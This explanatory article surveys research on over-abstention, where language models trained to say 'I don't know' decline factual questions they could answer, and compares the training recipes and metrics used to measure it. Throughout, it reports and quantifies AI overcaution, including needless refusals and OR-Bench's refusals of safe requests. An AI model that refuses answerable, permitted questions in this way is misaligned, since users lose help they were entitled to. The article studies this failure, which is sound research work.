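# Over-abstention in language models trained to say "I don't know"

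## What counts as declining a question the model can answer?

Over-abstention is when a language model trained to say "I don't know" says it to questions it could have answered correctly. A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how text continues, and chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one. These models state falsehoods as fluently as facts, which researchers call hallucination. Since about 2023, some researchers have tried to reduce hallucination by teaching models to decline questions beyond their knowledge. This reduces errors, but the models also tend to over-abstain, which is easy to miss if one counts only the errors.

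### Answering from memory

Most of this research tests what a model knows by asking it factual questions without supplying any documents. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, called this closed-book question answering, after exams that students take from memory. They started with T5, a Google model that had learned by filling in blanks in web documents, and fine-tuned it, meaning that they continued its training on a smaller set of examples of the behaviour they wanted. Each example gave the model a question, such as "When was Franklin D. Roosevelt born?", and the answer it had to produce, "1882". On TriviaQA, a collection of questions from quiz-league websites, the smallest T5, with 220 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that hold what a model has learned), got 29.1% of the test questions right, while the largest, with 11 billion,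 got 50.1%.

Every question in that training came with an answer, so the model never learns to decline and responds to every question with something that looks like an answer. Roberts and colleagues already noted that their model "hallucinates realistic-looking answers when it is unsure".

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a statistical reason for this. They asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for the first author's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. Birthdays are arbitrary facts, in that nothing else about a person predicts them, so a model that has not memorised a birthday cannot work it out from a pattern. The proof uses an easier task, sorting statements into valid ones and errors. Any model that generates text can also do this sorting, by counting a statement as valid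 if it rates the statement as probable enough. The rate of generated errors is at least roughly twice the rate of sorting mistakes, so a model must also make errors in generation where the sorting is hard. For arbitrary facts, this gives an estimate of the error rate. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model trained on that text should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong before any further training.

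Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but Kalai, Nachum and colleagues think most benchmarks discourage this (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, peer-reviewed, Nature, May 2026). These benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. A model that says "I don't know" to everything makes no errors but is useless, and any model that sometimes abstains falls between it and a model that always guesses.

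### Four outcomes

A known question is one that a model answers correctly when it has to answer, and an unknown question is one that it gets wrong. The model may answer or decline either kind, which makes four outcomes. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 600 right. After its developers train it to say "I don't know", it declines 150 of the 600 known questions and 280 of the 400 unknown ones.

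| | Model answers | Model declines | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known question | 450 (right) | 150 (needless) | 600 |
| Unknown question | 120 (wrong) | 280 (justified) | 400 |
| Total | 570 | 430 | 1,000 |

The model's errors have fallen from 40% of all questions to 12%, and its accuracy on the questions it answers has risen from 60% to 79% (450 of 570). But it now declines 150 of the 600 questions it used to answer correctly, so 35% of its 430 refusals were needless.

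The false-abstention rate is the share of known questions that the model declines, here 150 of 600, or 25%. Coverage is the share of all questions that it answers, here 57%. Risk is the share of answered questions that it gets wrong, here 120 of 570, or 21%. Risk differs from the 12% above, which divides the same 120 wrong answers by all the questions asked.

Several numbers are needed because declining questions lowers the error count even when the model chooses badly which ones to decline. Suppose the same model had declined 430 questions at random. It would have declined about 258 questions it knew and 172 it didn't, and errors would still have dropped from 40% of all questions to about 23%. Risk, the error rate among answered questions, would have stayed at 40%, because random abstention doesn't separate known questions from unknown ones. So any model that declined that often would get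 more than half of the drop in errors in the example, and the rest reflects some ability to tell known questions from unknown ones.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* against the single scores that papers on abstention often report. Any such score has to assign a value to abstaining. Plain accuracy counts an abstention as a wrong answer, the hallucination rate counts it as a right one, and accuracy minus hallucination rate puts it halfway between. On the 1,000 questions, training worsens accuracy (60% to 45%) but improves the hallucination rate (40% to 12%) and the difference between them (20 points to 33). Zhang and colleagues also compare a model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right with one that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first makes far fewer errors and the second gives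 far more correct answers, but neither fact shows which is better at choosing when to abstain. The second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about. They propose comparing risk at equal coverage, which seems right for ranking methods.

Coverage and risk don't measure how many questions the model could have answered. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* describes a benchmark of short factual questions in which each response is graded correct, incorrect or not attempted. OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a web summary of the Kalai paper, reports that on this benchmark gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% of the questions, got 22% right and got 26% wrong, while the older o4-mini declined 1%, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The two-point gap in correct answers doesn't show how many correct answers gpt-5-thinking-mini lost by abstaining, because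 the two are different models and may know different things. The "not attempted" grade covers both needless and justified refusals, and separating them requires a forced-answer test, in which gpt-5-thinking-mini is made to answer the questions it declined.

### Three reasons to decline

A model may also decline for reasons unrelated to what it knows. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on abstention, sorts the reasons into a fault in the query, a gap in the model's knowledge and a conflict with human values. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, created questions for each category. "When did the film Casino Royale come out?" has no single answer unless the user specifies which film. A request for a tutorial on picking a front-door lock calls for a refusal however much the model knows about locks. Their example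 of a knowledge gap is a question about who wrote *Starlight Reverie*, a novel that does not exist.

The last example, a question about who wrote an invented novel, is a poor illustration of missing knowledge. Like the question about the ambiguous film, it has no answer as posed. A clearer example is a question that has an answer the model doesn't know, such as the birthday that DeepSeek-V3 got wrong three times. Over-abstention in a model that has learned to say "I don't know" is a mistake only about this reason for declining, because the model declines as if it lacked knowledge that it has.

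Some evidence suggests that spotting a faulty question is a different skill from knowing facts. Closed-book accuracy rises steadily with model size, as it did for T5. But Meta's Llama 3.1 models, from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, had nearly the same average score on *AbstentionBench* (2025), a collection of tests built around questions that a model should not answer.

The term "over-refusal" has two meanings. Many papers on "I don't know" training use it for needless abstention. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) uses it for rejecting a safe request, such as a shop owner's question about common shoplifting methods, because it resembles a dangerous one. In that case the model can answer but refuses out of misplaced caution, so a figure for one kind of over-refusal does not measure the other.

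Mixing the reasons also distorts the measurements. Wen and colleagues list a false-abstention measure that divides the number of declined questions by the number of questions labeled as ones the model should answer, and Itai and colleagues calculate their over-abstention rate the same way. If all 1,000 questions in the example have proper answers and carry that label, the rate is 430 of 1,000, or 43%, against a false-abstention rate of 25%. The larger figure includes the 280 questions the model was right to decline. Itai and colleagues test Qwen3-4B, a model of about four billion parameters, on questions about real people and things, and it surely does not know all of the answers. Some of what they count as over-abstention may therefore be the model declining questions it could not answer.

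### When can a model answer?

"Answers correctly when it has to answer" sounds like a firm test until one tries to apply it.

Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. If a model answers each of 100 questions correctly in seven tries out of ten, asking each question once will class about 70 as known and 30 as unknown, even though the model knows all 100 equally well. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, instead ask each question ten times, score it by the share of right answers and set a threshold. This is an improvement, but the result still depends on the threshold chosen. At 50%, all 100 questions count as known, and at 80%, none do. Whether the model should answer them depends on the penalty for mistakes. If a right answer earns a point and a wrong one loses a point, answering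 gains 0.4 points per question on average. If a wrong answer loses three points, answering loses 0.2 points per question on average, so the refusals that looked needless are sensible.

Whether a model appears able to answer a question depends on the prompt about as much as on luck. Zhu and colleagues put TriviaQA questions to Llama 2 7B Chat, an open model from Meta. With an ordinary prompt, it got 54.0% right and 46.0% wrong. When they added an instruction to say "I don't know" where it did not know, it got 37.0% right and 21.7% wrong, and declined the remaining 41%. The model was not trained between the two runs. It seems sensible to count the 17 points' worth of lost correct answers as ones the model knew, since it gave them under the first prompt and the instruction cannot have removed a fact from the model.

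Conversely, a model can fail the bare question and succeed with help. *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?* (2021) found that BART, an earlier model, had trouble both remembering facts and answering questions from the facts it remembered. The paper proposed, among other fixes, asking the model to recall what it knows about the subject before answering. If a model answers correctly only after this step, whether it counts as knowing the answer depends on whether the test includes the step. A model also doesn't necessarily know everything it has read. In *NanoKnow* (2026), small models called nanochat did far better on questions when the prompt included a passage with the answer, even though the passages came from the models' own training text.

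Multiple-choice tests have the opposite fault, since they credit a model with knowledge it lacks. A model that guesses blindly among four options gets a quarter of the questions right. If it then learned to decline all of them, its false-abstention rate would be 100%, though it would have lost only lucky guesses. In the experiments of Zhu and colleagues, Llama 2 7B Chat got 45.6% on MMLU, a four-option exam covering many subjects. If it either knew an answer or guessed blindly, it knew only about 27% of the answers and got the other 18 points by luck. This is only a rough estimate, because real models also rule out one or two options and guess among the rest. For multiple choice, Zhu and colleagues score a model by the probability it gives to the right option, which at least separates a confident pick from a blind guess.

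Whether a question counts as one the model can answer also depends on how its answers are marked. Roberts and colleagues hand-checked 150 of T5's answers that automatic marking had counted as wrong. Only 62% were wrong. In 20 cases the answer was right but worded differently ("Katherine Kiernan Maria Mulgrew" for "Kate Mulgrew"), and in another 20 it was a correct answer missing from the key. The other 17 questions could not be answered without more context, such as one about the latest version of a piece of software. Strict marking would therefore class a fair number of questions the model can answer as unknown, and a model that declined them would get credit for good judgement.

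The last difficulty is that tuning changes what a model knows, while the table of four outcomes assumes it changes only whether the model answers. Zhang and colleagues counted how many answers turned from wrong to right, and how many from right to wrong, under TruthRL, a method that rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and scores abstentions in between. Across nine pairings of model and dataset, the net gain in right answers averaged about 5% of the questions answered. A list of known questions drawn up before tuning therefore omits questions the model has learned to answer and includes some it would now get wrong.

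## How are models trained to say "I don't know"?

The simplest way to get "I don't know" from a model is to ask for it, but how well this works varies a lot between models. In *Alignment for Honesty*, Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) told three sizes of Llama 2 Chat that they could decline a question if they didn't know the answer. Of the questions each model could not answer correctly with or without this instruction, the 7-billion-parameter model declined 62%, the 13-billion one 34% and the 70-billion one 18%. Given the same instruction, Alibaba's Qwen-Chat-7B stopped giving usable replies, and its accuracy fell from 44% to 1.5%. Many researchers have therefore turned to fine-tuning.

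### The shared recipe

Refusal-aware tuning is fine-tuning on questions where the target answer becomes "I don't know", or carries a mark of doubt, if the model did not seem to know the answer. Zhu and colleagues describe the basic form, which goes as follows:

1. Collect questions with reference answers, for example from TriviaQA.
2. Put each question to the untuned model, once or several times.
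3. Grade the answers against the reference and calculate the share that are right.
4. If the share reaches a chosen threshold, keep an answer as the training target. Otherwise, make "I don't know" the target.
5. Fine-tune the same model on the mixture.

Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times, saying "Canberra" four times and "Sydney" six times. The training target is "Canberra" if the threshold is 10% and "I don't know" if it is 50%.

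Fine-tuning then makes the target more probable as a response to the question. Each word of the target adds to a loss the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave that word. A word with a probability of 1% adds 4.6 and a word with a probability of 90% adds 0.1, so training to lower the average loss pushes the model towards the target's wording. If the target for the Australia question is "I don't know", the model becomes more likely to decline that question and, to some extent, questions it represents in a similar way. Training uses only the question and the target, not the ten answers that determined the label. To decline the right questions later, the model has to learn a feature that separates them from the questions it should answer. That feature could be its own uncertainty or a surface pattern, such as a topic on which it often failed.

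The argument for replacing answers comes from Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning* (short for refusal-aware instruction tuning). They say a model learns nearly all its facts in its first, long round of training, while fine-tuning mostly teaches it how to respond. If every fine-tuning question comes with a confident answer, even questions the model knows nothing about, the model learns to guess.

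Yang and colleagues have some evidence for this. They fine-tuned Llama 2 13B Chat on 8,000 trivia questions, supplying the reference answer for the roughly one quarter that the model didn't know. They then tested it on 1,000 easy questions that the untuned model had written and answered correctly. The fine-tuned model got 87.7% of them right. Models tuned on the same 8,000 questions, but with refusals in place of the unfamiliar answers, scored about 96%, or eight points higher. This is a fairer comparison than the untuned model's 100%, since the researchers had dropped every question that model got wrong.

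Since models know different things, the labels should come from the model that will be tuned. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, tested this by tuning Llama 2 7B Chat on labels made for two other models, Mistral and Baichuan 2. With its own labels, the model either answered correctly or rightly declined on 74.75% of test questions. This fell to 69.0% with Mistral's labels and 61.9% with Baichuan's. But the other models' labels also included more "I don't know" targets, and the models tuned on them declined more often, so the experiment can't show how much of the drop came from labelling the wrong questions and how much from training on too many refusals.

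### One answer per question

R-Tuning asks the untuned model each question once. If the answer matches the reference, the question goes into a "certain" set. Otherwise, it goes into an "uncertain" set. In the main version of the method, questions in both sets keep their reference answers, followed by the fixed question "Are you sure you accurately answered the question based on your internal knowledge?" and then "I am sure" for the certain set or "I am unsure" for the uncertain set.

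A model tuned this way answers every question and then labels its answer as sure or unsure. Whoever runs it has to decide whether to withhold the unsure answers. The training therefore still includes answers to questions the model got wrong, which Zhang, Diao and colleagues blame for hallucination, though here a warning follows each one. The 87.7% result doesn't show whether the warning removes the harm, because the answers in that training had no warnings.

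The extra label does make it possible to rank answers by confidence. Zhang, Diao and colleagues calculate confidence from the probability of the answer and the probability of "sure", and score the ranking by average precision, which is high when the right answers come near the top. They compared R-Tuning with ordinary fine-tuning on ParaRel, a set of simple factual questions, and on MMLU, for three models of 3 to 13 billion parameters. R-Tuning ranked answers better in 10 of 12 comparisons. The gain was less than half a point for every model on ParaRel questions from the same subject areas as the training data, but 17 points for the largest model on the equivalent MMLU questions.

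The replacement variant, R-Tuning-R, is closer to the shared recipe. It keeps the reference answer for questions classed as certain and replaces it for those classed as uncertain with one of 16 stock phrases, such as "The answer is uncertain", "There is much debate" and "It is impossible to know". Most of these phrases mean that nobody knows the answer, not just that the model doesn't, and the tuned model learns to give similar replies. Asked where the architect Hippolyte Le Bas died, it replied that this was impossible to know, although the reference answer is Paris. Such a reply counts as an abstention, but it is also false, because it presents a gap in the model's knowledge as a question with no answer.

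Zhang, Diao and colleagues preferred the version that keeps the answer, partly because replacement discards reference answers that could help training. Their replacement version also gives either an answer or an expression of doubt, never both, so it provides no confidence score for ranking the answers.

A variant of R-Tuning sorts the questions without reference answers. The untuned model answers each question ten times, and the variation in its answers is measured by entropy, which is zero when all ten agree and rises as they spread out. Four "Canberra" and six "Sydney" give an entropy of about 0.67. The half of the questions with the highest entropy get "I am unsure" and the rest get "I am sure". This ranked answers better than standard R-Tuning in all six ParaRel comparisons but in only two of six on MMLU. One weakness is that a question counts as certain if the model gives the same wrong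 answer all ten times. Another is that half the questions count as uncertain however much the model knows.

### Ten answers, at least one right

Yang and colleagues sample ten answers per question from the model and, in the basic version of their method, count a question as known if at least one answer is right. For known questions, the training target is one of the model's own correct answers rather than the reference answer. For unknown questions, the target is "I apologize, but I'm not able to provide an answer to the question."

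The 8,000 training questions came from TriviaQA and were chosen so that the model's most likely answer was right for half and wrong for the other half, to keep it from learning to decline too often or too rarely. Only about a quarter of the questions ended up as unknown, so the model must have answered roughly half of those it first got wrong correctly at least once in ten tries. The rule is lenient, since a model with a 10% chance of being right on each try passes it 65% of the time.

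ChatGPT grades each response by extracting the short answer from the longer text and rating how well it matches the reference. In both training and testing, the prompt includes a statement that it is appropriate to apologise and give no answer if the model doesn't know. The tuned model is therefore always reminded that it can abstain, which matters when comparing its results with those of models given only the question.

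The basic version treats a question that the model gets right once in ten tries exactly like one it gets right every time. Yang and colleagues tried two ways to pass on the difference. In the first, the answer to a known question starts with a statement of confidence based on the share of correct answers. This is either a percentage or a phrase, from "I'm really not sure about this, but" to "I'm absolutely certain that". Unknown questions still get the apology. (Hedged answers can also take the place of refusals altogether, which is a separate remedy.)

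The other approach, which they call Multisample, puts all ten answers into the training set as separate examples, with each wrong answer replaced by an apology. The Australia question would appear ten times, four times with "Canberra" and six times with the apology. This approach needs no threshold, and it makes the training set ten times larger. When a question has conflicting targets, a model minimizes its average loss by giving each target a probability equal to its share of the examples, so in principle it learns to decline the Australia question about 60% of the time. When it has to give its single most likely response, as in Yang and colleagues' tests, it should then decline most questions that it gets right less than half the time.

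### Ten answers, all right

Cheng and colleagues also sample ten answers but count a question as known only if all ten are right. This is strict, since a model with a 90% chance of being right on each try passes only 35% of the time. They mark an answer right if it contains the reference answer, a method that agrees with human graders about 90% of the time on TriviaQA. By this test, Llama 2 7B Chat knew 45% of the questions in their test set. Yang and colleagues, who asked for one answer and graded more flexibly, found that the same model got 69% of TriviaQA questions right. The two test sets are not identical, but much of the gap probably comes from the different definitions of knowing.

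In the supervised version, the training target for a known question is one of the model's own correct answers, and the target for an unknown question is a fixed response that begins "This question is beyond the scope of my knowledge". The data came from TriviaQA's 87,622 training questions, about ten times as many as Yang and colleagues used. Cheng and colleagues also tried thresholds from 0.1 upwards. At higher thresholds, more questions had a refusal as their target, and the tuned model declined more often.

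Researchers usually keep the version of a model that has the lowest loss on held-out examples. With Llama 2 70B Chat, that version tended to decline many questions the model knew, so Cheng and colleagues kept the version from the last round of training instead. They suspected that Meta's earlier training of the chat model was the cause. A low loss on the refusal examples did not mean that the model declined the right questions, which suggests that the method can easily make a model decline too often.

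Supervised tuning on these labels makes the model too cautious, so Cheng and colleagues added methods that train on preferences. They tuned a model on half of the labelled questions, then collected its responses to the other half and built pairs of a better and a worse response. For a known question, the better response is a correct answer and the worse one is the refusal, which trains the model directly against needless refusals. For an unknown question, the better response is the refusal and the worse one is a wrong answer.

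They used the pairs in three ways. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model directly on the pairs. For any response, let Δ be the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the model being trained to its probability under the starting model. The loss for a pair is −log σ(β(Δ of the better response − Δ of the worse one)), where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant, here 0.1. The loss falls as the better response gains probability relative to the worse one. With the ten-out-of-ten labels, DPO alone sometimes garbled the refusal sentence, so Cheng and colleagues added the ordinary loss with a weight of 0.01. The share of questions the model answered correctly or rightly declined rose from 66% to 78%. Some of this gain may come from the grading, which recognised a refusal by its exact wording.

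The other two ways start by training a separate reward model to score responses. In best-of-ten sampling, the tuned model writes ten responses and the reward model picks one, so each answer takes about ten times as much computation. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a form of reinforcement learning, trains the model on the questions to produce responses that score highly. PPO here still depends on the labels, because the reward model learned from pairs built on them.

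Their last method, hindsight instruction relabelling, avoids choosing one threshold by combining ten training sets, made with thresholds from 0.1 to 1.0. It puts a confidence level before each question, from 1.0 for the most lenient threshold to 0.1 for the strictest. In an eleventh set, at level 0, every target is a refusal. Users can make the tuned model answer more or fewer questions by changing the level in the prompt.

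### One question under each recipe

The table shows what each method would do with the Australia question, assuming the model answers "Canberra" four times in ten and "Sydney" the rest of the time, and answers "Sydney" when asked only once.

| Method | Status of the question | Training target |
|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning, main version | Uncertain | "Canberra", then "I am unsure" |
| R-Tuning, replacement variant | Uncertain | A phrase such as "It is not known" |
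| Yang and colleagues, basic version | Known (at least 1 of 10 right) | "Canberra" |
| Yang and colleagues, stated confidence | Known | "Canberra", after a statement of about 40% confidence |
| Yang and colleagues, Multisample | Each answer judged separately | "Canberra" four times, the apology six times |
| Cheng and colleagues, supervised | Unknown (not all 10 right) | The refusal |
| Cheng and colleagues, preference pairs | Unknown | The refusal, preferred to "Sydney" |
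| Cheng and colleagues, relabelling | Depends on the stated level | "Canberra" at levels 0.7 to 1.0, the refusal at 0.6 and below |

So one model with one record of answers can learn to say "Canberra" or to decline, and a developer's choice of threshold settles which.

### After 2024

These methods date from 2023 and 2024, but researchers still used them in 2026. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained R-Tuning as one of three baselines when they compared training a model to abstain with withholding its answers afterwards. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced the responses in 2.5% of the training data with abstentions. Unlike the earlier methods, theirs chose examples by estimating which ones most affected how often a model abstains, without testing whether the model knew the answer. The replacements made four open models of about 1 to 7 billion parameters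 decline more questions that have no known answer, and worked better than rewriting the same number of random examples.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues point out two practical drawbacks of the 2023 and 2024 methods. The first is that sampling takes a lot of compute. Cheng and colleagues had to generate and grade about 876,000 answers, ten for each of 87,622 questions, before they could start tuning. The second is that the labels describe the model as it was when it gave those answers, so they may be out of date once training has changed it, and a new version of the model needs new labels.

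Later work has largely moved to reinforcement learning that scores each response during training, so nobody has to sort the questions into known and unknown beforehand. TruthRL, for example, gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. It still needs reference answers to grade the responses. If the model starts answering "Canberra" halfway through training, it gets +1 from then on, whereas under Cheng and colleagues' supervised method the target would still be a refusal.

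## How many answerable questions do tuned models decline?

In published studies, models tuned and tested on trivia questions decline from about 7% to 43% of the questions counted as known. Part of that range reflects real differences between models and training methods, and part comes from how each study decides what the model knew.

### Counting needless refusals

Needless refusals are harder to count than wrong answers because a refusal contains no answer to check against a key. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Rejection Improves Reliability*, treat this as a classification problem. Let A be the number of questions a model answers, K the number it knows, and AK the number it both knows and answers. Precision, AK/A, can be computed by marking the answers the model gives. Recall, AK/K, also requires K, which includes the known questions that the model declined. In the earlier example of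 1,000 questions, precision is 450/570, or 79%, and recall is 450/600, or 75%. The false-abstention rate is one minus recall, or 25%.

Xu and colleagues also warn against comparing these figures across models, because each model can answer a different share of the questions. A model that can answer only the easiest 300 questions may recognise them more easily than a model that can answer 600, including many whose answers it has only partly learned.

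Researchers can find K with a forced-answer test. The test takes little work before tuning, because untuned chat models rarely decline to answer. Cheng and colleagues searched the responses of Llama 2 7B Chat for phrases such as "I don't know", "not sure" and "Sorry", and very few contained one. The untuned model's ordinary answers therefore show which questions it can get right, and researchers can then check how the tuned model responds to those questions. They could also run the test after tuning, by telling the tuned model to answer the questions it declined. This would count anything the model learned during tuning, but a model trained to decline might keep declining, or answer worse than it could. Yang and colleagues, Cheng and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues all use the untuned model as their baseline.

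The most direct measure is the over-conservativeness score of Yang and colleagues. They compare the two versions of a model question by question and calculate:

over-conservativeness = (questions right before tuning and declined after) ÷ (all questions right before tuning)

In the example this is 150/600, the same 25%. The denominator includes questions that the tuned model still answers but now gets wrong. Yang and colleagues regard those as forgetting, a different kind of damage, and use plain accuracy to measure it. Their prudence score measures justified refusals. It is the share of questions that the tuned model declined, out of those that neither version answered correctly. An honesty score averages prudence with one minus over-conservativeness. A model that never declines scores 0 on both over-conservativeness (the best possible) and prudence (the worst possible), so its honesty score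 is 50%.

Only the tuned model gets the prompt that allows an apology, so the score combines the effect of the training with the effect of the prompt.

Cheng and colleagues sort the tuned model's responses into four quadrants: right answers, wrong answers, justified refusals and needless refusals. They report each quadrant as a share of all questions, so the false-abstention rate is the share of needless refusals divided by the share of questions the model knew. The right answers also include lucky ones, where the tuned model correctly answers a question that the labels class as unknown.

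### Scoring gains and losses together

These measures describe over-abstention but don't show which of two tuned models is better overall. For that, Zhu and colleagues propose the Truthful Helpfulness Score, which requires only the shares of right and wrong answers before and after tuning.

Imagine a graph with the share of right answers on the horizontal axis and the share of wrong answers on the vertical one. The untuned model is a point (c₀, w₀), the tuned model a point (c₁, w₁), and a perfect model sits at (1, 0). Draw a line from the origin to the untuned model. If a model declines questions at random, its right and wrong answers shrink in the same proportion and its point slides down this line. If it declines mostly questions it would have got wrong, its point falls below the line. The score is the area of the triangle between the origin, the untuned model and the tuned model, divided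 by the area of the same triangle for a perfect model, with a minus sign if the tuned model lies above the line. Twice the first area is c₁w₀ − w₁c₀ and twice the second is w₀, so the score reduces to:

score = c₁ − w₁ × (c₀/w₀)

The score is the percentage of right answers minus a penalty for wrong ones. The penalty per wrong answer is the untuned model's ratio of right to wrong answers, which is 600/400 = 1.5 in the running example. The tuned model got 45% right and 12% wrong, so it scores 45 − 1.5 × 12 = 27 points. The model that declined 430 questions at random got about 34.2% right and 22.8% wrong, so it scores 0, as it should.

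To show why other scores fall short, Zhu and colleagues imagined four tuned versions, here called A to D, of a model that gets 50 of 100 questions right before tuning. They consider each version better than the one before.

| | Untuned | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 50 | 30 | 30 | 50 | 100 |
| Wrong | 50 | 20 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Declined | 0 | 50 | 55 | 50 | 0 |
| Known questions declined | 0 | 10 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
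| Honesty score | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.794 | 1 | 1 |
| Reliability score | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.548 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Truthful Helpfulness Score | 0 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 1 |

Model B gives as many right answers as A and fewer wrong ones, so a user would prefer B, but A scores slightly higher on the honesty score of Yang and colleagues. B declines 15 of the 50 questions that the untuned model got right, against 10 for A, which lowers its score by 0.05. B also gets five questions right that the untuned model got wrong, but these affect its score only by dropping out of the denominator of its prudence, which rises from 40/50 to 40/45.

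The reliability score of Xu and colleagues also wrongly ranks A above B, but for a different reason. It multiplies the share of questions answered by the share not answered wrongly, then adds the share declined times the share answered right. A scores 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55, and B scores 0.45 × 0.85 + 0.55 × 0.3 = 0.548. The honesty score also does not distinguish C, which declines exactly the questions the untuned model got wrong, from D, which has learned to answer all of them.

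Zhu and colleagues report truthful rates of 0.80 for A and 0.75 for B, but these figures look mistaken. The truthful rate, as Cheng and colleagues define it, adds right answers and justified refusals. Both models have 30 right answers and 40 justified refusals in Zhu and colleagues' counts, so both should score 0.70. The truthful rate still doesn't rank B above A, so the criticism holds.

In the example, B declines 30% of the questions that the untuned model answered correctly and A declines 20%, so B over-abstains more, even though it is the more useful model. The Truthful Helpfulness Score cannot show this because it does not track individual questions. Zhu and colleagues read a negative score as a sign of severe over-abstention, but a model can also get one by turning right answers into wrong ones without declining anything.

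The penalty for a wrong answer is also somewhat arbitrary, since it depends on the untuned model and not on the consequences of the mistake. On TriviaQA, a wrong answer offsets 1.2 right ones for Llama 2 7B Chat and 2.0 for the more accurate Llama 3 8B Instruct. Someone checking a drug dose would presumably want a larger penalty than someone doing a crossword.

### From 45% to 29%

Zhu and colleagues introduce over-abstention by reporting that tuning cut accuracy from 45.05% to 28.57% on TriviaQA and from 24.65% to 15.93% on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. The figures come from an experiment by Cheng and colleagues with Llama 2 7B Chat. The "before" figures are the shares of questions that the untuned model got right ten times out of ten, not its accuracy, and the "after" figures are the shares that the tuned model got right in one attempt.

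In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, the same untuned model answered 54.0% of the same 11,313 TriviaQA questions correctly, which is a better "before" figure. The two teams' set-ups seem close enough to compare, because both also tested the untuned model with the same instruction to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know, and it got 37.4% right in one experiment and 37.0% in the other. On this basis, tuning cut the share of right answers from about 54% to 29%, a loss of nearly half, so the quoted fall of 16 points is too small.

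A tuned model can lose a right answer by refusing or by answering wrongly, and the quadrants of Cheng and colleagues help separate the two. The untuned model answered 45.05% of the questions correctly ten times out of ten. The tuned model declined 19.2% of all questions despite this perfect record, a false-abstention rate of about 43%. This is a bad result because the model was most reliable on these questions. The tuned model also declined 84% of the questions labelled unknown, so it could separate the two groups to some extent. But it declined 65% of all questions, and 29% of those refusals were needless.

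Needless refusals fell with model size, to 17.5% of all questions for the 13-billion-parameter model and 10.8% for the 70-billion-parameter model. Dividing these by the share of questions each model knew, estimated as its right answers plus its needless refusals, gives false-abstention rates of about 34% and 16%. The same method gives 40% for the smallest model, slightly below its true rate of 43%.

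Accuracy also depended on the training method. When Cheng and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on preference pairs with DPO, it answered 39.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 28.6% after supervised tuning and 37.4% with the instruction alone.

### Lower rates from a more lenient recipe

Yang and colleagues found much less over-abstention on TriviaQA. The table compares a Llama 2 Chat model that was only told it may decline with one tuned using the version of their method that puts confidence into words. They tested each model on 9,960 questions.

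| Model size | Known questions declined, prompt only | Known questions declined, tuned | Prudence, prompt only | Prudence, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 36.6% | 11.4% | 62.1% | 56.0% |
| 13 billion | 12.5% | 10.7% | 33.8% | 58.9% |
| 70 billion | 4.9% | 6.5% | 18.3% | 51.4% |

Tuning cut the smallest model's needless refusals by more than two thirds and its justified refusals only slightly. It nearly tripled the largest model's justified refusals and added few needless ones. So the training did not make these models decline indiscriminately, and for the two smaller sizes it reduced the over-abstention that the prompt alone had caused.

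The training method made a smaller difference. Yang and colleagues tried four methods on the 13-billion-parameter model. The basic version, which treats a question as known if at least one answer in ten is right, had the lowest false-abstention rate, at 9.9%, and Multisample had the highest, at 15.9%. Multisample also declined the most unknown questions, 67.7% against 47.7% for the basic version. After verbal-confidence tuning, three other open chat models of about 7 billion parameters (Qwen, InternLM and Baichuan2) had false-abstention rates of 14% to 16%.

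Accuracy alone would have hidden most of this over-abstention. After verbal-confidence tuning, the 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy was 73.3%, against 73.7% before, even though it declined 10.7% of the questions it used to get right, or about 8% of all questions. The tuned model may have made up for these by correctly answering some questions that the untuned one got wrong. Yang and colleagues also count a response as accurate if it contains the right answer next to an apology, while the over-conservativeness score treats such a response as declining.

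Cheng and colleagues found that their tuned model declined 43% of known questions, while Yang and colleagues found a rate of 11% for a model of the same size. Their different definitions of a known question don't explain the gap. Cheng and colleagues count a question as known if the untuned model gets it right ten times out of ten, whereas Yang and colleagues require only that its single most likely answer be right. Yang and colleagues' known questions therefore include many that the model gets right only some of the time. One would expect a tuned model to decline more of those, which would make their rate the higher of the two.

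The training is a likelier explanation. Yang and colleagues turned about a quarter of their 8,000 training questions into refusals and went through the set once or twice. Cheng and colleagues used a strict standard that counted 55% of the test questions as unknown, and their training questions came from the same collection. They trained on about 79,000 questions for up to ten passes, with a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) 100 times higher. Any of these differences could have produced more refusals, but because the two studies differ in all of them, comparing the studies can't show how much each one contributed.

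### Lost answers and declined questions

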